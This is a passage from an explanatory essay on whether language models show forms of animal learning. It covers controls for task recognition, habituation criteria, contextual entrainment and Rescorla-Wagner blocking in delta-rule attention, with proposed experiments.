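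Thomas's rule is in the spirit of Morgan's canon, named after the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan. When several explanations of an animal's behaviour are plausible, the canon favours the one that appeals to lower mental faculties. For a language model, the lower explanation is often that it copied a word, and the higher one that it learned a rule.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* reviews the objections to Morgan's canon. It is often unclear which faculty is lower, and simplicity can favour either side, since one general ability may explain many results more simply than a separate habit for each. Morgan's own argument was that higher faculties evolve from lower ones and are therefore rarer in nature, not that lower-level explanations are simpler. His argument gives no reason to favour low-level explanations in a transformer, which did not evolve.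 A better reason to suspect copying is that researchers have found the attention heads that do it.

Strict controls also increase the risk of the opposite error, failing a learner on a test that does not suit it. This can easily happen, as with the pigeons that matched new items only after pecking the sample more often. The philosopher Cameron Buckner adds that people overrate their own thinking and then judge animals by the inflated standard.

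Language models can fail for equally superficial reasons. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave models eight examples that all had the same label, and the models kept repeating it, even for items from the other class. This lowered accuracy in instruction-tuned models by 52 to 87 percentage points when the prompt was raw text. With the chat format, the loss shrank to 18 points in one of them, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, though the benefit varied between model families. A model can also give a wrong answer when its middle layers contain the right one. Liu decoded the middle layers of the smaller Llama-3.2-1B as if they were the last and found the correct answer there almost every time, but later layers overrode it.

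### Explanations peculiar to language models

| Other explanation | Control | Sign that the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| The model recognises a familiar task | Random or flipped labels, or shuffled pairings | The answers barely change |
| The model has read about the experiment | Invented words in an unfamiliar setting | Success disappears |
| The instructions reveal the answer | Instructions that do not name the task or the rule | Success disappears |
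| The model copies recent words | A different order, and a test cue that never appeared before | The answer follows the latest outcome, or the new cue gets the same answer |
| The model prefers a label or a position | Swapped labels and swapped order | The model sticks to the label or the position |
| The model works out the answer in writing | An immediate answer without written reasoning | Success disappears |

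The training text of a large model almost certainly includes accounts of the classic animal experiments, so a model may answer a prompt about bells, dogs and food by recalling Pavlov's result. Test material from widely used benchmarks also appears in training data, and Niu et al. cite a survey that found contamination levels of 1% to 45%. They avoided this problem by building tasks from random tokens. Every model they tested with at least 410 million parameters could copy a random sequence with at least 93% accuracy after seeing it once.

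But invented words can make a test unfair. Niu et al. also found that copying got worse with rarer tokens, and a tokenizer may split an invented word into rare fragments. If a model fails with "wug" and "dax", the experimenter should repeat the test with common words in arbitrary roles before concluding that the model cannot learn the relation.

Models can strongly prefer certain positions. Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, was given examples in which the answer was always the word at a certain position in a list of four. It got 78% right for the first position, 22% for the second, 30% for the third and 90% for the last. Models can also have biases about labels. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, noticed that even the label "0" was biased towards negative reviews, so they reassigned the labels for every prompt. Tests of reversal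 learning need to do the same, because otherwise a model that merely prefers one label will seem to learn one half of the task quickly and the other half slowly.

A model that writes out its reasoning can name the textbook experiment and deduce the expected result, in which case the test measures its knowledge of psychology. De Wynter found that written reasoning also made accuracy especially sensitive to differences between the examples and the test items. But some tasks may need intermediate steps, so banning written reasoning could make the test unsuitable. The safest course is to run the test with and without written reasoning and report the results separately.

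### Task recognition and task learning

Pan and colleagues call it task recognition when a model uses examples to identify a task it already knows, and task learning when it picks up a new mapping from inputs to labels. They define pure recognition with an equation. If *x* is the test item, *y* its label, and *x*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ the inputs and labels of the examples, then

*p*(*y* | *x*, {(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ)}) = *p*(*y* | *x*, {*x*ᵢ}, {*y*ᵢ})

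Compare the model's predictions when the prompt shows which label belongs to which input with its predictions when the prompt contains the same inputs and labels but not the pairings. If the predictions are the same, the pairings make no difference. Shuffling the labels tests this directly, much as Rescorla's random schedules test whether a rat has learned a contingency.

The best-known result of this kind seemed to show that pairing each example text with its correct label hardly matters. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested six models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters on up to 26 datasets, normally with 16 examples per prompt. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered performance by 0 to 5 percentage points in nearly all models, averaging 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions. Replacing the example texts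 with unrelated sentences usually lowered it more, by 3 to 16 points. The examples seemed to help mainly by showing what kind of text and what labels to expect.

Random labels are a weak test, however, because about half of them are still right in a two-label task. Flipping every label makes them all wrong. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models 16 flipped examples per class and scored the answers against the normal labels, so a model that followed the examples would score below 50%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, while the original GPT-3 models fell only to chance. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, but the versions trained to follow instructions never dropped clearly below chance. Wei and colleagues concluded that only large models can override what they had already learned about the labels.

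Pan and colleagues found a similar effect of size when they replaced the labels with numbers, letters or symbols. Scores with random labels stayed flat as models grew, while scores with these abstract labels rose with model size and with more examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with the normal ones. All these models are now old, but the experiments established that a model can recognize a task without learning it from the examples.

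In later work, the effect of model size looks less like a threshold. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and concluded that they cannot flip their labels. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct followed the flipped labels on film reviews only about 52% of the time. The headline "semantic override rate" of exactly zero is uninformative, because it counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which no answer can do. The prompts also told the model to classify the sentiment as positive or negative, so a model that followed the instruction would fail the test. The flipped examples still had a large effect. A single one lowered accuracy on sentiment by 5 to 10 points, and eight lowered it by more than 40. Krishna Kumar stopped at eight examples, whereas Wei and colleagues had used 32 for a task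 with two labels.

*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports the opposite result for models as small as 1.2 billion parameters, including some that are not transformers. All the models learned flipped labels to some degree on tasks that test understanding of the context, and those with self-attention gained most from extra examples. Small models can therefore learn a flipped mapping, but prior knowledge still interferes. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that LLaMA and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with flipped labels than with normal ones, even with the most examples tested.

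Liu's experiments revise the conclusion that labels hardly matter. Liu reproduced the small effect of random labels, but found a much larger effect when every description in the prompt, including those of dogs, was labelled "cat". Models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters then identified at most 12% of dogs correctly, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. This could still be a kind of learning, since eight examples labelled "cat" are decent evidence that the answer is always "cat". In a more telling test, with nonsense labels assigned at random, four models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those labels and less than 0.2% on "dog". The models drew their answers from the labels in the prompt even though there was no rule to learn. An experimenter therefore cannot infer that a model has learned a rule just because it answers with a new label.

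Consistent nonsense labels are not a perfect control either. *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* (2024) points out that a model could classify a review as positive as usual, then look up which nonsense word accompanied the positive examples. It would have learned a new name for a category it already had, which is much less than learning the category.

Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *ICL CIPHERS*, therefore scrambled the inputs instead. In one version, a given word always had the same substitute, so every "school" became "apple". In the other, each occurrence got a random substitute, which left nothing consistent to learn. They swapped only words of similar frequency to guard against the problem with rare tokens. With 20 examples, Llama-3.1-8B classified 72.3% of scrambled product reviews correctly under the consistent code and 64.7% under the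 random one. The consistent code helped in 13 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, but never by more than 9.5 points, and a 70-billion-parameter model gained no more than the 8-billion one. This is good evidence of task learning because the two versions differ only in consistency. The results also suggest that much of the accuracy came from words that were still readable.

The distinction between task recognition and task learning also matters for experiments on attention heads. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) found partly different heads for the two processes. Recognition heads attend more to the labels in the examples, and learning heads attend more to the item to be labelled. Induction heads helped mainly by identifying the possible labels rather than by favouring the correct one. If disabling them sharply reduces a model's accuracy, the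 cause may be impaired task recognition rather than loss of the learned mapping.

### A test for a predictive cue

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a model can learn from a prompt that a sound predicts an outcome. The prompt explains only that each entry gives a sound and then the state of a panel. It lists 16 entries, eight with the sound "mip" and eight with "none". The panel is "lomp" in eight entries and "tarv" in the other eight. The list might begin:

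*mip lomp, none tarv, none tarv, mip lomp*

The experimenter adds either "mip" or "none" after the 16 entries and records the probability that the model gives to "lomp" as the next word. The score is the probability after "mip" minus the probability after "none". The subtraction is necessary because a model could give "lomp" a high probability everywhere without having learned that "mip" signals it.

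| Prompt | "lomp" after "mip" | "lomp" after "none" | Sound in the test | Score if the model has learned the relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | mip | About +0.5 |
| Shuffled control | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 | mip | About 0 |
| Reversed control | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 | mip | About −0.5 |
| New-sound control | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | fep | Clearly lower than for "mip" |

Every list ends with *mip tarv, none lomp*. These entries contradict the main relation, so a model that copies recent words cannot get a positive score. The experimenter repeats the test with many orders and many sets of invented words, and swaps the roles of "lomp" and "tarv" in half of the prompts. Because the score comes from the next word, the model cannot write out any reasoning first.

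The pattern in the last column would show that the model has learned what "mip" signals. Other patterns would mean something else:

- If the main and shuffled prompts give the same positive score, the relation in the list did not produce it. The model may already associate the words with each other.
- If "fep" scores as high as "mip", the model has learned only that a sound of some kind precedes "lomp".
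- If the score is strongly negative in every prompt with "mip", the model is probably copying whatever followed the latest "mip" and the latest "none".
- If the reversed prompt gives a score of zero, the model may learn that a sound makes an outcome likelier but not that it makes one less likely.
- If every score is near zero, the model may be unable to learn the relation, or the test may be unsuitable. The experimenter should try common words, a longer list and a perfect pairing before choosing between these explanations.

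### Three grades of evidence

Even a perfect set of scores would not reveal how the model had learned. It might, for example, average over everything that followed earlier occurrences of "mip", or use some more general estimate of contingency. Evidence for a form of learning in a model therefore comes in three grades:

1. Resemblance only: the model's behaviour looks like an animal result, but at least one obvious alternative explanation remains open.
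2. Controlled demonstration: comparison prompts rule out the plausible alternatives, and the effect holds across different wordings.
3. Mechanism known: there is a controlled demonstration, and researchers have also changed the behaviour as predicted by intervening on specific parts of the model.

A model's behavior can misleadingly resemble a form of animal learning. In one test of conditioning, apparent spontaneous recovery (the return of an extinguished response after a pause) disappeared under proper controls. The cipher experiment by Fang and colleagues is a small, controlled demonstration of task learning.

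Liu's work on repeated labels shows what the highest grade requires. Liu gave Pythia-1B a prompt in which all eight examples had the same label, the opposite of the right answer for the test item. Replacing the attention activations in three layers with those from a correctly labelled prompt raised the probability of the correct answer from 0.048 to 0.431, almost the 0.443 that the correct labels produced. This technique, activation patching, showed that those layers are enough to correct the error. But switching off the individual heads that seemed most responsible did not remove the error, so the mechanism is only partly known.

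A grade applies to one claim about particular models, so a known mechanism in a two-layer transformer does not raise the grade of a similar result in a large pretrained model. A failure also needs a control, such as an easier version of the test with the same words, format and instructions.

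## Do language models habituate to repetition?

Habituation is the lowest of Thomas's levels, so if his hierarchy holds for language models, those that reach higher levels should also habituate. Whether they do depends on what counts as the model's response. A worm retreats less and less from repeated taps, whereas a model that has read a phrase several times gives it a higher probability than before, which seems to be the opposite of habituation. But the higher probability also makes the phrase less surprising, so the model does seem to habituate if surprise is the response.

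### Criteria for habituation

A cat turns its head towards a ringing bell, but less and less as the ringing continues. If a mouse then runs past, the cat may turn its head again at the next ring. Davis and Egger, in *Habituation and Sensitization in Vertebrates*, use this example to introduce nine features of habituation that Thompson and Spencer listed in 1966. The right-hand column below gives a possible equivalent of each for a model that reads text.

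| Criterion of 1966 | Possible equivalent for a text model |
|---|---|
| 1. The response declines as the stimulus repeats | The response to a phrase declines each time it recurs |
| 2. The response recovers if the stimulus stops | The response returns after a stretch of unrelated text |
| 3. Habituation gets faster over several series | The decline is faster in a second run of repetitions |
| 4. More frequent stimuli habituate faster | The decline is faster with fewer tokens between repetitions |
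| 5. Weaker stimuli habituate faster | Unclear; perhaps the decline is faster for less startling phrases |
| 6. Extra repetitions delay recovery even after the response has levelled off | The same |
| 7. Habituation generalises to other stimuli | Paraphrases also lose some of their effect |
| 8. Another stimulus, usually a strong one, restores the response (dishabituation) | A startling sentence restores the response to the original phrase |
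| 9. The restoring stimulus loses its effect with repetition | The startling sentence restores less each time |

Only the first two are necessary, according to Smart, Shvartsman and Mönnigmann (2026), in *Dynamical principles of habituation across substrates and scales*. Their simplest model shows how little these two require:

d*x*/d*t* = *βu* − *αx*

*y* = *u* / (1 + *x*ᴺ)

Here *u* is the stimulus, *y* is the response and *x* is a memory of recent stimulation. Each stimulus raises *x*, which weakens the next response. When the stimulus stops, *x* decays at rate *α* and the response recovers. Even a circuit with a capacitor and a diode can behave in much the same way.

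Dishabituation and stimulus specificity are more informative because they help to rule out fatigue and dulled senses. A cat that had gone deaf would not turn towards the bell after seeing a mouse, and a cat with tired neck muscles would ignore a new sound as well as the old one. The 1966 list mentions only generalisation to other stimuli, but a 2009 revision made it explicit that the decline should be at least partly specific to the repeated stimulus.

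Repetition can also strengthen a response, which psychologists call sensitization. Groves and Thompson proposed in 1970 that a stimulus, especially a novel or intense one, can cause habituation and sensitization at the same time, and that the visible response is their net result. Habituation may therefore be taking place even when the response stays steady or rises.

Psychologists have adapted the criteria to unusual responses before. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* applies them to the value of a reward and predicts, for example, that an animal working for food will slow down during a session and work faster again at the start of the next. The main difficulty with a text model is that nothing happens in it between tokens, so an experimenter can withhold a phrase only by supplying other text. Recovery and dishabituation then differ only in what that text contains.

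Smart and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that transformers would recover. On their account, recovery happens because the memory of past stimulation fades, whereas attention can retrieve a token from anywhere in the context. The prediction is reasonable, but a trained model could still learn to favour recent tokens. They cite no experiment that tests a transformer for habituation.

### What repetition does to a model's predictions

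In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-2 XL and four Llama models questions preceded by unhelpful text. For example, they put a fact about bananas, a fact about the capital of Canada or the single random word "Promotion" before a question about the colour of mangoes. In every condition, the word from the added text became a more probable answer. Such words normally had probabilities between 0.00001 and 0.001, which could rise 10- to 100-fold. They call this effect contextual entrainment. Unlike copying by induction heads, it does not require the word before the first occurrence to appear again.

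Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, looked for the same effect on whole sentences in 26 models from seven families. A prompt might contain "Paris is part of France" and then ask which country Tokyo is in. Liu and Chu measured how much the context sentence *c* gained as an answer to the question *q* from its presence in the prompt:

*E* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ [log *p*(*c*ᵢ | *c*, *q*, *c*₁…*c*ᵢ₋₁) − log *p*(*c*ᵢ | *q*, *c*₁…*c*ᵢ₋₁)]

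The sentence has *n* tokens, and *c*ᵢ is the *i*th. In six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, *E* averaged 2.02 across 16 kinds of fact. If the logarithms are natural, token probabilities rose by a factor of about 7.5 (geometric mean).

The context also changed the answers the models wrote. Llama-3.1-8B answered 79.4% of questions correctly without context, 44.7% after a true sentence about something else, and 22.4% after a false sentence about the subject of the question. Accuracy fell less in the instruction-tuned version, which scored 79.2%, 73.0% and 55.3% in the same conditions.

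Liu and Chu then switched off 2% to 4% of the attention heads, the same ones for every kind of fact, and *E* fell from 2.02 to 1.11. Switching off heads selected separately for each kind of fact reduced it to 0.05, while switching off random heads left it at 2.01. The evidence for entrainment in these models therefore reaches the highest grade, "mechanism known". Liu and Chu did not test habituation, so this grade does not apply to it.

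Entrainment declines with model size in some cases and increases in others. Liu and Chu found that it usually declined, for example from 3.91 to 3.35 on opinion statements between the Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 32 billion parameters. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured changes in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, and found two opposite trends in the older Cerebras-GPT models. Between 111 million and 13 billion parameters, the boost to a false answer from the context fell from 9.69 to 2.30, but the boost to a random word rose from 0.82 to 1.97. Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models copy more but are also better at filtering out claims that conflict with what they have learned. This explanation may not hold generally, because entrainment by false sentences increased slightly with size in Liu and Chu's newer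 models.

Habituation experiments repeat a stimulus many times, but these studies mostly presented the context once. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) comes closer to the animal procedure by repeating a sentence 100 times and tracking the average probability of its tokens. Researchers call the typical pattern self-reinforcement, which Ono Filho (2026) describes in *Interrupting the Loop* as a token becoming more probable each time it repeats. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) offers a simple explanation. In 5.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, the more often a word had already appeared, the more likely it was to recur. A model trained to predict such text should learn the same regularity.

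Ono Filho uses "habituation" for a way to reduce repetitive output. The software divides a token's probability by 1.15 for each time the token occurred in the last 512 positions, so five occurrences cut it by about half. The probability recovers as old occurrences drop out of the window. This imitates the first two criteria quite well, but the experimenter imposes the rule on the model's output rather than the model learning it.

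Repetition can also remove almost all of a model's uncertainty. Kantroo, Wagner and Machta (2025), in *In-Context Learning can distort the relationship between sequence likelihoods and biological fitness*, tested protein models, whose tokens are amino acids. One of these, ESM2, is a masked model, which predicts a hidden token from the tokens on both sides. They measured its pseudo-perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options left for each hidden amino acid. When they joined a second copy to each of 1,000 protein sequences, this number fell to about one, which means near certainty. Random sequences gave the same result, so memorised proteins could not explain it. The uncertainty returned when they also hid the matching amino acid in the second copy, but not when they hid a different one, so ESM2 was evidently taking the answer from the copy.

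Models with other architectures behaved differently. A convolutional model became certain only if the repeated unit was shorter than about 70 amino acids. A model based on Mamba, which carries a running memory state, grew more certain gradually, over as many as 32 copies of a short sequence. This gradual change looks more like an animal's habituation curve than ESM2's sudden jump does.

People also get better at predicting repeated text, but more slowly. In *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023) showed 100 people passages from spoken stories, one word at a time. Each passage appeared two to four times, and participants had to type the next word about every 13 words. On one passage, the correlation between their accuracy and GPT-2's was 0.87 on the first presentation, 0.24 on the second and 0.05 on the third. People improved modestly,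 while GPT-2 was almost perfect after a single presentation.

Vaidya and colleagues traced the difference to heads in a middle layer that behave like induction heads. When they added a bias towards recent words that decayed as human memory does, GPT-2's accuracy on other passages became more like people's. The original model's recall evidently faded too little, and without fading it is hard to see how a habituated response would recover.

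### Is expectation the opposite of habituation?

The surprise (or surprisal) of a token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to it. This is the same quantity as the training loss. If repetition raises a word's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01, its surprise falls from 9.2 to 4.6. Liu and Chu's average gain of 2.02 in log probability is therefore a fall of 2.02 in surprise per token. The same result looks like sensitization if the response is measured as probability, and like habituation if it is measured as surprise.

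Surprise is a better counterpart to the worm's response than probability is. The worm retreats after the tap, whereas a model assigns a probability before the next token arrives, so a high probability is more like expecting the tap than reacting to it. In 1960 the psychologist E. N. Sokolov proposed that expectation causes habituation. On this theory, the brain builds a model of a repeated stimulus and suppresses the response when new input matches it.

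Surprise in people also corresponds to a measurable response, the N400, a brain wave that is larger for unexpected words. *How well does surprisal explain N400 amplitude under different experimental conditions?* (2020) reports that the surprisal of two recurrent language models generally predicted the size of the N400, with clear exceptions. The N400 can shrink over the course of a story. *Animate, or Inanimate, That is the Question for Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which an object that behaved like a living character produced a large N400 at first, but by later mentions its N400 was hardly larger than a normal character's. The story, rather than repetition of the word, explained the decline. A fall in surprise can therefore come from understanding the context, and is not by itself evidence of habituation.

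A more serious problem is that surprise is a score the experimenter calculates, and the model may do nothing differently when a token is surprising. Sokolov's theory has two steps, predicting a stimulus and suppressing the response when the stimulus matches the prediction. Entrainment is evidence only for something like the first. Prediction could also come entirely from associations, as when an induction head copies what followed a word last time. Habituation is usually considered nonassociative, meaning that repeating a stimulus is enough to produce it. Entrainment by a random word fits this description better than copying does, because the word becomes more probable without a matching cue.

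The model's internal activations are a third candidate for the response. Neuroscientists call a weaker neural response to a repeated stimulus repetition suppression, but the available results from language models show the opposite. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) averaged the activity of four neurons in Gemma-2B over 1,000 texts and found that it rose as repetition continued. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) found that neurons that responded strongly to the first token of a text also responded strongly to repeated tokens. Both papers examined neurons selected for a particular role, so the activity of other neurons, and even total activity, could have fallen at the same time. There is no known peer-reviewed study of repetition suppression inside a language model.

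Increased expectation is therefore better seen as a possible cause of habituation than as its opposite. The evidence shows only that language models do something resembling habituation, since no known study has found a declining response and also tested for recovery, stimulus specificity and dishabituation. No model has failed a fair test either, so it remains open whether language models show this lowest level of animal learning.

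### An experiment that would meet the criteria

A suitable response would be something the model does after the stimulus. Suppose the prompt is a log from an invented machine, in which a minor event, such as "the grey lamp blinked", recurs at irregular intervals among varied entries. At a chosen point, the experimenter asks for a one-line report and records the probability that it mentions the latest blink. Each measurement uses a fresh run, so that earlier reports cannot influence later ones. The experimenter also records the surprise of the event and the activations it produces, and analyses them separately. The main tests are:

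1. **Decline.** The model reports after 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 blinks, in logs of equal length. The probability of a mention should fall.
2. **Stimulus specificity.** After 20 blinks, a different event occurs instead. The model should mention it about as often as it would in a log without blinks.
3. **Recovery.** Between 100 and 10,000 tokens of ordinary entries separate the last two blinks. Mentions should become more likely with distance even though all the earlier blinks are still in the context window.
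4. **Dishabituation.** A startling event occurs just before the final blink. Mentions of the blink should increase more than after an ordinary entry of the same length.

An event that has never occurred before, tested at the same positions, provides a baseline for recovery. *Attention as Conditioning* (2025) used such a baseline to remove a general drift in the predictions, which helped show that an apparent recovery in small transformers was spurious. Experiments should also vary the strength of the startling event. Stahlman (2011) found that a ten-second noise at 89 decibels did not restore crabs' withdrawal from a visual predator, but a 50-second noise at 95 decibels did.

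Experiments that compare different intervals between stimuli need to use the same final test for every interval. According to Davis and Egger, responses decline faster when stimuli come at short intervals, but a 1970 experiment found more habituation after long intervals when all the animals had the same test. *Habituation* (2023) recommends a common test for this reason.

A large pretrained model could still pass by imitating human writers, who stop mentioning familiar events. To check this, the experimenter could train a small transformer on artificial logs in which an event is just as likely to be mentioned after many occurrences as after the first. If this model still mentioned an event less as it recurred, imitation could not be the cause. If mentions declined only in the pretrained model, the experimenter could then find the attention heads responsible and switch them off. Mentions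 of the repeated event should then return to their original level, while mentions of new events stay the same.

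## Do transformers show classical conditioning?

A model that reads "dax blue" and later continues "dax" with "blue" shows classical conditioning, if that means only learning that one event signals another. But animals do more than record which events occur together. They learn little about a cue that adds no new information, even when it always comes before the outcome. Small transformers with delta-rule attention learn in much the same way, while those with standard softmax attention do not. These softmax models do reproduce renewal, another feature of animal conditioning, in which an extinguished response returns in its original setting. No known study has tested large pretrained models for either effect with proper controls.

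### Prediction error and Kamin blocking

Suppose a rat learns to expect food after a tone. The experimenter then turns on a light with the tone before each delivery of food. Although the light always precedes food, the rat barely responds when the light later comes on alone. A rat trained only with the tone and light together responds to the light much more. This is Kamin blocking, which Leon Kamin described in 1969. (It is unrelated to the "blocking advantage" in *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning in humans* (2024), which comes from practising related examples together.) Schmidt and De Houwer point out in *Cue Competition and Incidental Learning* (2019) that blocking is a problem for any theory in which co-occurrence is enough for learning.

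Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed an explanation in 1972. In their rule, each cue has an associative strength *V*, which measures how strongly it predicts the outcome. On every trial, the strength of each cue *x* that is present changes by

Δ*V*ₓ = *αβ*(*λ* − Σ*V*)

Here *λ* is the maximum strength the outcome can support, and it is zero on trials without the outcome. Σ*V* is the total strength of all the cues present, which amounts to the animal's prediction. The difference between the two is the prediction error. The learning rate *αβ* depends on how noticeable the cue and the outcome are. *PALMS* (Fixman, Abati and colleagues, 2026), a paper on software for simulating conditioning, describes adding up the predictions of all the cues as the crucial innovation. Earlier rules compared the outcome with the strength of one cue at a time.

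Blocking occurs because the error depends on the summed strengths of all the cues present. With a learning rate of 0.3 and *λ* = 1, the tone gains 0.3 on the first trial and 0.21 on the second. Each trial shrinks the error to 70% of its previous size, so after eight trials the tone's strength is 1 − 0.7⁸ = 0.942. An error of only 0.058 remains when the light first appears, so tone and light each gain 0.3 × 0.058 = 0.017 on the first joint trial. Because both cues gain strength, each joint trial shrinks the error to 40% of its previous size. After eight joint trials, the light's strength is about 0.029.

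In a control group, the first phase pairs the food with some other cue. The error is therefore 1 when tone and light first appear, and the light ends up with a strength of about 0.5. The blocking index compares the two groups:

1 − 0.029 / 0.5 = 1 − 0.7⁸ = 0.942

An index of 1 would mean complete blocking. The number of joint trials cancels out because it affects both groups in the same proportion. A rule that records only co-occurrence adds the same amount to the light's strength whenever light and food come together, whatever the tone already predicts, so the light is equally strong in both groups and the index is 0.

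### Delta-rule attention as the Rescorla-Wagner rule

Softmax attention keeps the key and value of every earlier token. Some other forms of attention compress all of them into a single memory, a matrix *S* of fixed size. The simplest of these, linear attention, adds the product of each new key and value to the matrix:

*S*ₜ = *S*ₜ₋₁ + *k*ₜᵀ*v*ₜ

This is a rule of mere co-occurrence. Delta-rule attention first reads out what the memory already predicts for the new key, and stores only the difference between that prediction and the actual value:

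*S*ₜ = *S*ₜ₋₁ + *β*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ(*v*ₜ − *k*ₜ*S*ₜ₋₁)

Mu Qiao of Meta proves in *Attention as Conditioning*, simply by substituting symbols, that this update rule is the Rescorla-Wagner rule term for term. The key is the cue, the value is the outcome, the matrix holds the associative strengths, and *β*ₜ is the learning rate. The product *k*ₜ*S*ₜ₋₁ corresponds to Σ*V*, since multiplying the matrix by a key that combines two cues adds their strengths. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto noticed in 1981 that the Rescorla-Wagner rule was the same as the delta rule, an older error-correcting rule by Widrow and Hoff.

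The update matches the Rescorla-Wagner model, but some other parts of the process differ. A transformer computes a new learning rate *β*ₜ from each token, whereas Rescorla and Wagner fixed the rate for each cue and outcome. At test, the query serves as the cue, and training can make a cue's query different from its key.

Softmax attention has no equivalent of this rule. Each layer stores a new key and value unchanged, whatever the earlier tokens predicted, so prediction error has no effect on what the layer stores.

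The difference also matters for some large models. Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear combine softmax layers with layers that use gated versions of the delta rule, while MiniMax-01 combines them with layers that use a gated co-occurrence rule. A gate makes the memory fade. This weakens blocking because the first cue loses strength while the second is still gaining it. Qiao calculated that with a gate that keeps 90% of the memory at each step, the blocking index falls from 0.712 after one joint trial to 0.156 after sixteen.

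### Results in small trained transformers

In a trained network, learned layers surround the memory and could cancel these effects. Qiao therefore trained transformers with one or two layers and no MLP blocks to recall random lists of 4 to 16 pairs. Each pair consisted of a cue vector and an outcome vector. Qiao then ran the conditioning tests, which were not part of the training. The table gives the main results.

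| Test | Delta-rule attention | Softmax attention |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking index | 0.259 with one layer, 0.253 with two | 0.006 with one layer, 0.007 with two |
| Response lost in extinction, one layer | 13.9% | 94.2% |
| Share of the old association left after re-pairing, one layer | 0.065 | 0.676 |
| Renewal in the original context | None in 18 of 21 error-correcting models | 38.8% with one layer, 43.8% with two |

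The blocking indices are on a different scale from the 0.942 in the worked example. Qiao presented the blocked cue with another cue that predicted a different outcome, and measured how far the blocked cue shifted the answer towards its own outcome. Linear attention, the co-occurrence rule, scored 0.020 with one layer. Blocking in the one-layer delta-rule models also rose by 0.087 when the first phase had four pairings instead of one, as the equation predicts, while other rules changed by at most 0.015. The two-layer result is less certain because it rests on three models that differed a lot.

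On a simpler measure, based only on the direction of the model's output, the one-layer delta-rule models had an index of just 0.083. The equation predicts 0.956 with the learning rates that the attention heads actually used, and Qiao traced the causes of the gap. Replaying the heads' real keys and values reduced the index to 0.466, mainly because the key for two cues together was not the sum of their separate keys. The output layers and the measure itself accounted for the rest of the drop. The evidence for blocking in small delta-rule transformers is unusually complete and reaches the highest grade, "mechanism known", although the equation predicts the direction of the effects much better than their size.

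**Backward blocking.** Here the order is reversed: the tone and light first come together, and then the tone comes alone. Qiao derived and simulated the results but did not test trained models. Under the delta rule, the light's strength stays at 0.5, because tone-only trials do not change the strength of an absent cue. If the keys of the two cues overlap, the light even gains strength. In MesaNet, an architecture that recalculates the best fit to all the trials at every step, the light's strength instead falls from 0.5 to almost zero. Backward blocking could therefore distinguish a model that corrects its errors one trial at a time from one that refits all the trials so far.

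During **extinction**, the outcome no longer follows the cue, so *λ* is zero, the prediction error turns negative and the cue loses strength. The delta-rule equation predicts a 97% loss after ten such trials. In the trained one-layer models, the cue lost only 13.9% of its strength after eight, and it lost 9.3% when unrelated pairs replaced the extinction trials. In a separate test with two cues, the extinguished cue lost 10.5% and the other lost 1.6%, so at least some of the loss was specific to the extinguished cue.

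Softmax models lost far more, even though they don't correct errors when they store a token. Qiao lists extinction as an effect that needs prediction error, but these results make it a poor test of whether a model uses it. The softmax loss also depended on the training cues, dropping from about 95% to between 3% and 5% when the cues were dense random vectors rather than small sets of active features.

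**Re-pairing.** Qiao paired a cue five times with one outcome and then five times with another. Delta-rule models overwrote almost all of the first association, while softmax models kept about two thirds of it and gave a blend of the two outcomes. When Qiao trained models on lists in which every pairing changed halfway through, softmax models scored a perfect 1.000 on recalling the new outcomes, and delta-rule models scored 0.964. Softmax attention can evidently learn to prefer the latest pairing, rather than blend the two, if its training rewards that.

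**Spontaneous recovery.** Two-layer delta-rule models showed an apparent recovery of 8.11% after a pause, but two controls removed nearly all of it:

1. Some tests came later in the sequence than any position in training, where the model's signals for position still had their initial values. Qiao moved the tests to positions that training had covered.
2. The models leaned for a while towards whatever outcome had appeared in the list, even in response to a cue they had never seen. Qiao measured this drift with a new cue and took it into account.

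With both controls, the largest average rise in any of 20 settings was 0.29%. In the second control, the gap between the extinguished cue and the new one grew by as much as 26.5%, but only because the response to the new cue faded faster, so the wider gap does not show recovery. Some recovery did appear in a later check, where Qiao filled the pause with blank tokens after especially strong extinction. The response of six one-layer delta-rule models then rose 12.4% above the control.

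### Why softmax attention shows renewal but not blocking

To test for renewal, Qiao paired a cue with an outcome in the presence of one context token, extinguished it in the presence of a second, and then tested it with the first again. Qiao subtracted the response to a new cue in each context, so that a response to the context alone would not count as renewal. The three error-correcting models that showed renewal were among those with the strongest extinction.

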